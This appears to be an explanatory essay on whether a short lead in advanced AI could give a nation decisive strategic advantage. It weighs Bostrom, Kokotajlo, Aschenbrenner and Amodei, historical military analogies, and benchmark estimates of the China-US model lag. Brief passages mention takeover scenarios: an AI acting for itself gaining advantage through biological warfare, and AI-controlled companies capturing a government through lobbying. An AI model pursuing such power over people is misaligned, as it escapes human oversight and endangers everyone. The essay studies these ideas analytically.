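# Would a head start of a few years in advanced AI decide national power?

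## The claim that a short lead in AI could settle who dominates

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do by thinking, such as writing programs or designing experiments. The most capable AI systems, or models, come from a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. These companies train and run their models on large clusters of specialised chips, and the computing power available for this is called compute. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the US share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at about 15 percent.

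The United States and China are the main contenders for leadership in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company behind the Claude models, describes China as the only other country with well-funded and talented laboratories chasing the frontier. The American position depends on allies. Nvidia and other American firms design the best AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced of them, and South Korean firms such as Samsung make chips and memory. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to produce such chips in volume, and Japanese firms make other tools for the same factories. An American lead is therefore a coalition's lead, and some of the coalition's most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims.

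Some strategists hold that a lead of only a year or two could permanently decide which power dominates the world. In the strongest form of the argument, one state is first to build AI that does the work of top scientists and engineers, and runs millions of copies of it. The copies improve AI itself, then weapons, robots and factories, many times faster than humans could. A rival one year behind in AI falls decades behind in military technology before it can copy the breakthrough. The leader can then disarm that rival, including its nuclear arsenal, with little loss to itself, and prevent anyone from ever catching up. Sceptics answer that rivals caught up with earlier strategic technologies, often within a few years, and that software is easier to copy than a bomb.

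### The terms of the argument

The leader's gain is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable the project that builds the AI "to achieve complete world domination". Under this definition, a state that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have the advantage.

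Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that takes months counts as fast, and one that takes many years counts as slow, though Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs of hours, days or weeks.

How much a lead matters depends on how AI affects the economy and research. In the modest case, AI adds to output as earlier technologies did. In the middle case, it replaces most human labour but does not cause runaway progress in research. In the fast case, AI rapidly accelerates its own progress, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. The strongest form of the claim assumes the fast case. A weaker form could hold in the middle case, where the leader might grow rich sooner and spend the money on chips and weapons.

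### Five premises

The argument has five premises, and a different question tests each of them.

1. One state is ahead when AI reaches a critical level. Writers place that level anywhere from AGI to well beyond it, and many leave the lead itself vague. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much and for how long. The question to settle is how many years ahead would be enough.
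2. Progress after that point is fast or feeds on itself. Without this, a follower a year behind stays a year behind, and the year may not mean much. The test is what happens when AI takes over AI research, and whether AI can also design and build its own chips.
3. Rivals cannot copy quickly enough. Here the evidence is the record of how quickly rivals catch up, in AI and elsewhere. Bostrom accepted that imitation slows a leader down, but doubted that it always does. A follower too far behind may no longer be able to absorb what the leader has found, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead.
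4. AI ability turns into economic and military power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, treats this as a subject in its own right and looks for the mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence. Much turns on what AI adds to output when it is only useful labour, and what it adds when it replaces most workers.
5. Rivals cannot stop or balance the leader in time. They have options: sabotage, alliances, a move against Taiwan, nuclear threats. What needs an answer is how a lead in AI would become power over states that can still use them.

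The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. But the premises are linked. Very fast progress would give rivals less time to copy and react, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff has reason to find some of the other premises more likely too. That is one reason why people who disagree about takeoff tend to disagree about the rest of the argument.

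### Being first, being dominant, staying dominant

Talk of "winning" the AI race usually mixes up three things. One is being first, which means that a laboratory in one country reaches some level of AI before anyone else. This need not give the country any power. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because its copies might work for many owners. This is roughly what happens when companies sell their models around the world.

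A state is dominant only in relation to other powers at a given moment. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. A state that can ruin its rival but cannot prevent retaliation does not dominate it.

Staying dominant requires even more, because the leader has to hold off future challengers as well as present ones. Bostrom treated this as a separate step. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would have to use it to disable its competitors and set up what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A leader may also reach lasting dominance more slowly, through economic competition. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a competition in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

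Being first with a powerful technology does not always bring dominance. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but its monopoly never gave it control over the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

### From Bostrom to Amodei

Bostrom listed six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second power got each one between one and 60 months after the first. He reasoned that an AI takeoff of days or weeks would be shorter than nearly all of those gaps, so only one project would go through it. If the takeoff took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

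Bostrom worked through an intermediate case, a takeoff that lasts a year. For the first nine months, people still do most of the work of improving the AI. The AI then reaches a crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three months later it is a strong superintelligence. A follower six months behind is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The follower is no further behind in time than at the start, but the gap in capability has grown, and Bostrom thought this gap would give the leader a decisive advantage. The result depends on the assumption that progress speeds up sharply near the end.

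Grace's guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. New technologies normally spread, Christiano wrote, because a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the whole world does, and earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea of a laboratory taking over the world, but a weaker one when the leader is a superpower, which starts with a large share of the world's output and so needs a far smaller jump.

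Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) questioned whether a decisive advantage requires a sudden takeoff. A sudden takeoff would be enough, but so might a modest edge in one kind of attack, if defending against it is hard enough. Sotala's example is an AI that is good at biological warfare and passable at logistics. The essay concerns an AI acting for itself, and the example fits states less well because, as the essay notes, a plague can spread back to the country that released it. Even so, the argument that a short lead could settle who dominates needs less runaway progress where attack is much easier than defence.

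By 2024 the claim was being made about nations rather than single projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thought, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He granted that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down. He also thought that China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and by stealing the key algorithms, or the finished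 models, from laboratories with poor security. His claim is therefore conditional, since he thought a lead would be decisive if it existed but that theft would erase it on the course he saw.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the more careful version in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. If China could get those chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such models. In that unipolar world, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to make smarter AI.

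People quoting that sentence can easily leave out the hedges around it. The unipolar world arrives "at least temporarily", it is "unclear" whether it will last, the durable advantage is "at least the possibility", and the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. In the bipolar passage, Amodei warned that China could take a commanding lead even with AI no better than America's, by directing more talent and capital to military uses and drawing on its industrial base. On that account, a state could dominate without any lead in AI, which fits poorly with the idea that the lead is what counts.

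Anthropic is firmer about the mechanism in its 2026 paper, arguing that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms and a durable lead. It estimates the attainable lead at 12 to 24 months. But it also says that the competition has no finish line, and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so its case for holding them back deserves some extra scrutiny.

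### How the idea reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows American fears of an AI race from their start in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind those controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked.

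The US chip export controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to Transformer, it was only afterwards that many in policy circles came to believe that AGI is close, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever gets it first will gain lasting dominance. So the theory of decisive advantage probably did more to justify and extend the policy than to start it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) traces the policy to two other sources, the wish to govern AI through its hardware and a fashion for "choke point" technologies, and describes how the policy drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. It also objects that Bostrom never meant his concept of decisive advantage to apply to great-power rivalry. That is only partly right, since Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that came close to a takeoff, and powerful states to steal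 or destroy foreign projects.

In January 2025, days before leaving office as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether China or America prevails in AI (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). A year later he sounded less sure. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Tal Feldman, argued that strategy should allow for several futures, because nobody knows whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, or whether China is even racing for the frontier.

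The Trump administration kept the word "dominance" but changed its meaning. The 2025 AI Action Plan sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology, and several officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American hardware and software. Under this definition, countries compete for market share, which is a reason to sell chips to China, whereas the older theory gives a reason to withhold them.

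China's published plans give little sign of a race to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and China's chief planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Published plans are weak evidence of what a government does in secret, but Transformer also found no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's compute, which a state drive for AGI would need.

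### A direct challenge

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), written for the Asia Society by Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business, rejects the theory that a lead in AI brings decisive advantage. Graylin argues that no threshold in AI confers omnipotence and that rivals can replicate any system that crosses one. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the U.S. government was tightening its controls. Models are becoming cheap commodities, so the advantage passes to whoever puts them to use, and the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model.

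The point about a finish line does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because his example only requires the gap between two systems to grow. The shrinking gap is better evidence, but the two camps draw opposite conclusions from it. Graylin takes it as a sign that denial fails. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and concludes that stricter rules would widen the gap again. The record also comes from years when people still led AI research, so it can't show how fast a rival would follow once AI leads it.

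Graylin's strongest objection is that a government's lead could disappear within weeks or months unless it is willing to launch an all-out pre-emptive strike with untested systems, and that even a successful strike would bring devastating retaliation. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would prevent the retaliation. It would have to do so before the follower caught up, and the leader would have to be sure enough of this protection to risk its own cities.

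## How many years ahead would be enough

The first of the five premises is that one state is ahead when AI reaches a critical level. A one-year lead is small in most technologies. Strategists who think it would be enough in AI compare it with the decades-long leads that decided past wars, and argue that AI will compress decades of progress into months. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) quantified this comparison in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

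### The 30-year conjecture

Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He was answering people who expect such a takeoff. Many of them got their view from Paul Christiano, who thought the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. On this view, many competitors improve step by step, trade with each other and steal from each other, so nobody gets far enough ahead to rule. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's speeds but rejected that conclusion.

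Kokotajlo began with a thought experiment about time travel, in which he rated countries on the Elo scale used for chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910, had it been able to go back and fight it. More generally, he conjectured that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it stood 30 years before.

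Most of his evidence came from ships and aircraft. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared, and those steamships were obsolete a decade or so later. The battleship *Dreadnought* also made earlier battleships obsolete. He used "obsolete" to mean roughly that one new ship could defeat the combined fleets of the old kind. Fighter aircraft sent against fighters built 30 years earlier would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to colonialism, in which small countries with better technology beat sprawling empires. He thought any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

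If a 30-year lead were enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be enough when progress runs ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it runs 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could use secrecy to stay ahead of the rest of the world, even if the others together made more discoveries. In his simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets leads. Its lead grows if it adds secrets even slightly faster than the runner-up. Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

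In Kokotajlo's example, the leading project starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own conversion rate gives five to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

### Germany in 1910, Iraq in 1991

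The naval examples are weaker evidence than they look. A dreadnought could sink older battleships, but a country gains from that only while its rivals have no dreadnoughts of their own. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany commissioned its first dreadnought in 1909. Countries with the necessary shipyards and steelworks switched to the new design, and the naval race started again. Kokotajlo acknowledged that no state ever got 30 years ahead of the other leading powers, so his conjecture is about wars that never took place.

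A reader objected to the time-travel scenario because the German army of 1939 relied on imports and on the industrial economy around it. A Germany sent back to 1910 would have no Soviet Union to trade with, and the factories of 1910 could not supply fuel and steel in the quantity or quality its forces needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would overrun western Europe before its own economy collapsed, or else rebuild its industry in a year or two and then conquer the world. The reader expected the tanks to run out of fuel first. Nobody can settle that argument, but the objection also applies to AI. A country a year ahead in AI would still buy its machine tools and minerals from a world that is a year behind, and the American lead depends on factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

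Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors and tank sights, and early stealth aircraft. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of three years, the top of his one-to-three-year range, would be worth 30 years. A one-year lead would match the Gulf War only if progress ran at least 20 times as fast as normal.

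Analysts disagree about how much of the coalition's success in the 1991 Gulf War came from technology. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967. Every published forecast had been too high, most of them by more than a factor of ten. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that better weapons alone can't explain this. Two divisions of U.S. Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks, without the thermal sights or modern armour of the Army's tanks, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though some of the Iraqi divisions they met fought back. Bombing hadn't already won the war either, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign. Biddle argued that Iraqi mistakes let the new weapons work as well in battle as they did on the test range, and that against a more skilful enemy, coalition losses would probably have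 reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts. He also credited technology, because many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's, but none had lost so much while inflicting so few losses on the winner.

Biddle was explaining why the coalition's losses were so low, and the argument about AI depends on low losses. A state that sets out to disarm a nuclear rival can't accept the losses a skilful defender might inflict, since a handful of surviving warheads could destroy its cities. The coalition also had a limited aim, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power. One short war against a badly prepared army without nuclear weapons can show that a lead of decades makes some victories very easy, but not that the same lead would give control over a major power.

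In the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days and lost seven service members, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Judged by losses alone, the war resembles the 1991 Gulf War. But Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. It had prepared for two decades and had a decentralised command that could keep fighting after losing its leaders. Shuker and Milburn judge in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) that Iran then negotiated from a stronger position than it had held before the war.

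*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It blames the American defeat on increasingly obsolete weapons and a lack of large AI-enabled drone and anti-drone forces, and rejects the idea that drone warfare favours small countries. If so, the United States was behind in the weapons that mattered, and the war is poor evidence about what a real lead would do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* finds that American precision weapons performed well but that Washington had no strategy for turning force into a political result. In that case, a longer technological lead might not have helped much. The war also makes it harder to believe that a country's lead is a single number of years, because the United States was far ahead of Iran in airpower but short of cheap drones.

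### A lead in time and a lead in distance

A few months after publishing his essay, Kokotajlo realized he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught. He said the original argument was wrong in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in distance is how much more the leader knows or can do at the same moment. Kokotajlo measured distance by the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. If the follower moves at a steady pace, the lead in time equals the lead in distance divided by that pace. A follower that is three advances behind and makes one advance a year is three years behind. If it makes ten a year, it is still three advances behind but only 0.3 years behind.

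In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that secrecy could increase the number of advances by which a project leads, but he treated that lead as if it were measured in years. A lead of a given number of years takes more secrets to maintain as progress speeds up. A three-year lead requires three secret advances at one advance a year, but 30 at ten a year. Kokotajlo later concluded that if the leader makes only a small share of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

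Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on where progress comes from. Kokotajlo pictured two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens with two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. The leader has more ideas to build on, so it works faster and its lead in capability grows, but the follower later speeds up in the same way and stays the same amount of time behind.

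Now suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public work that its rivals can use too. In Kokotajlo's image, a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the leader's acceleration. The leader still gains a little ground, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

In an invented example, nine public advances reach both projects each year, the leader adds one of its own, and the follower adds 0.8. After five years, the lead has grown from three advances to four. The follower once needed three years to make three advances, but at this new pace it can make four in about five months.

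| Situation | Pace of progress | Lead in distance | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1 advance a year | 3 advances | 3 years |
| After it, if each side relies on its own discoveries | 10 a year | 30 advances | 3 years |
| After it, if both sides share 90% of progress | about 10 a year | 4 advances | about 0.4 years |

### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still stood by the 30-year conjecture. At one advance a year, a 30-year lead is 30 advances. At ten a year, 30 advances take three years, and at 100 a year they take 0.3 years. So if the lead in time that a conqueror needs shrinks proportionally as progress speeds up, the lead in distance, measured in advances, stays the same. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo guessed that this would make a better model, but he had no data to test it.

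In the table, the leader that relies on its own discoveries reaches the 30-advance mark because progress speeds up while its lead stays at three years. The leader in the world of shared progress has only four advances. A short head start can therefore become decisive, but only if progress accelerates a great deal and the leader's discoveries stay mostly its own.

States can partly control, through policy, how much progress is shared with rivals. If American companies make most of the discoveries that both sides use, they can publish less, which would hurt China more than it hurts them. How much this helps depends on how fast rivals copy what they can see, and on whether leaks speed up along with research.

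Christiano, the best-known sceptic of a takeover by one project, agreed in his reply to the 2019 essay that a great power might plausibly outpace its rivals in technology until it could beat them easily in a war. He added that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. His objection was about companies, which lose revenue when they keep their technology to themselves, whereas a government can pay for secrecy out of taxes.

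Kokotajlo was unsure after the review. His corrected model implies that a decisive advantage is unlikely when many projects take part in the takeoff. But he also believed that sudden takeovers have happened many times in history and that power has become increasingly concentrated. He thought one man could have come to rule the world if the 20th century had gone a little differently.

He also saw exceptions to the model. One company might do 30 percent of the research that matters for power, which he thought would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A small group might also take over a large one from within. His example was a company, probably one already controlled by its own AIs, capturing the U.S. government through lobbying and activism.

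By 2025 Kokotajlo was arguing for a view closer to his original one. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he estimated that a six-month lead, with everything moving 100 times faster, would be worth about 50 years in military terms. Even a country as small as Israel might then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The multiplication is right this time, but the estimate assumes that the leader keeps all six months through the speed-up. Kokotajlo expected that it would, because AIs would replace the people who now know the secrets, and a foreign intelligence service couldn't place a human spy among the AIs.

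His Israeli example had a different problem. He had given the United States more than ten times Israel's compute, and he conceded that with that much it would catch up pretty fast, so he had to stipulate that it would need six more months. Unlike the two cars on the ramp, two countries are seldom identical, and a follower with more chips, power plants or engineers can shorten its lag without copying anything.

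### War, bargaining and growth

In war, how much better the leader's weapons are matters more than how many years ahead it is, because armies fight with the weapons they have. The lead in years determines how long the advantage lasts, and so how soon the leader would have to use it. A lead in AI models is a poor guide to the gap between weapons in service. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American systems by three to six months, but dismisses the gap as militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to put new models to use. A lead of a few months would become a lead in weapons only if AI also sped up testing, production and training. The leader would also need its advantage to be in the right abilities. Disarming a nuclear power takes an overwhelming lead in a few abilities, such as finding submarines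 and stopping missiles, and a moderate lead in everything else would not make up for failing at those.

Time matters more in bargaining, where the outcome depends on how long each side can wait. Tom Davidson, whose essay on outgrowing the world had prompted the 2025 discussion, gave the example of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. Suppose one company builds superintelligence and wants ASML's help to make better chips. If the runner-up is six months behind, ASML can hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by stealing ASML's data, buying the firm, or outbidding it for its suppliers and building its own machines within six months. Davidson doubted it, since ASML keeps key knowledge offline and in its engineers' heads, and built its factories from many years' worth of its suppliers' output. But he conceded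 that ASML could not wait for a runner-up if the leader held back every rival for years, for instance by sabotage.

A leader can also use its head start to take more care over safety. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and check that its systems are safe. With a two-year lead it could do that and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind unless its rival also paused.

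How much a one-year lead changes the relative size of two economies depends on how fast they grow. National output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. At that rate, an economy one year ahead of another on the same path is about 2 percent larger. If output doubled every year, it would be twice as large, and if output doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large.

At any constant growth rate the ratio then stays where it is. It widens by itself only if growth keeps accelerating, which Davidson thinks could happen once an economy can turn its output into more AI and robot workers. His essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), illustrates this with the equation

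Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output after t years, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Take a leader that starts with twice the follower's output, and choose k so that the leader's output would become infinite after 50 years. (The equation must obviously fail before then.) After 25 years the leader's economy is three times the size of the follower's, and after 40 years it is six times the size. All along, the follower is exactly 50 years behind on the same curve. These are Kokotajlo's two cars again, with output in place of speed.

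A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded freely among themselves, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest, the leader or its trading bloc would need more than half of world output and would also have to stop the others from copying its technology. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so preventing copying is the harder problem for them.

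## How quickly rivals catch up

The United States and its allies already have large enough economies to sustain a lead, so whether they keep it depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy what they build. So far, rivals have taken months to copy their AI models. Most measurements of this lag compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models have been Chinese since 2025, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

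### Three months or eight

The most recent estimate is that the best open-weight model trails closed models by about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which rates them on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

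The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it then grew daily because no better open model came out. The method also slightly understates the lag, because an open model that falls between two closed ones is matched to the date of the later, better one. On Raschka's chart, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, exactly the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. But on a composite of four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. By that measure, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

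The U.S. government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a much larger figure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

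CAISI estimated model ability and test difficulty by choosing the values that best fitted all the results. By this measure, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched the American model GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months old.

CAISI's scores show what accounts for the six months. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, and public questions end up in training data. Old tests also become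 too easy to measure the gap between strong models, which might score 96 and 99 percent in mathematics however far apart they really are.

That probably accounts for part of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Raschka's of three. The dates also matter, because the estimates were made seven months apart and a new generation of Chinese models came out in between.

In cybersecurity, the ability in these tests with the most direct military use, the gap looks wider than Raschka's three months. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the gap, puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old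 closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and there GLM-5.2 only matched a model nearly seven months old. AISI gave this result less weight because it had few such simulations. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The two governments then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored far below the best American models, but did not give the lag in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The models were also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the program with each of about 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did not do so with any.

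| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, partly on unpublished tests | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Open models on private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on a general index, average since January | 4 months |
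| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 93 days |

Some widely reported figures measure gaps in score or rank rather than time. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the Chinese lag at a record low of 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). This figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one benchmark with Anthropic's 83.4, and it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to gain the remaining 2.3 points. Rankings are an even worse guide to how far behind a company is in time. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth between July and September because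 four American companies released new models.

All these figures also leave out models that are not publicly available. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A contest between states depends on the best model each government can obtain, and by that measure the American lead could be longer than the public one. The figures could also overstate the lead. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, so the best open model may no longer be the best Chinese one.

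The number of months by which rivals lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put it at about three in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI saw the lag shrink in cybersecurity. Measured by capability instead of time, GPT-5.5 stood 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means roughly 13 times better odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

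### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of catching up began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The company kept the details secret, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users partly to protect its competitive advantage. But the announcement included a graph showing that the model's scores rose steadily as it used more computing power to think.

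Tom Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce (*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*). A laboratory that wants better models has dozens of ideas to try, and most of them fail after months of expensive work. After September 2024, every laboratory knew which idea had worked and that more compute would make it work better.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement. It had trained its own base model on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding correct answers. One version developed long, self-correcting reasoning without any human examples to imitate. DeepSeek published the method and the weights. Its chatbot also showed users the full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden. It was the first consumer chatbot to do so, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight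 models* (2025).

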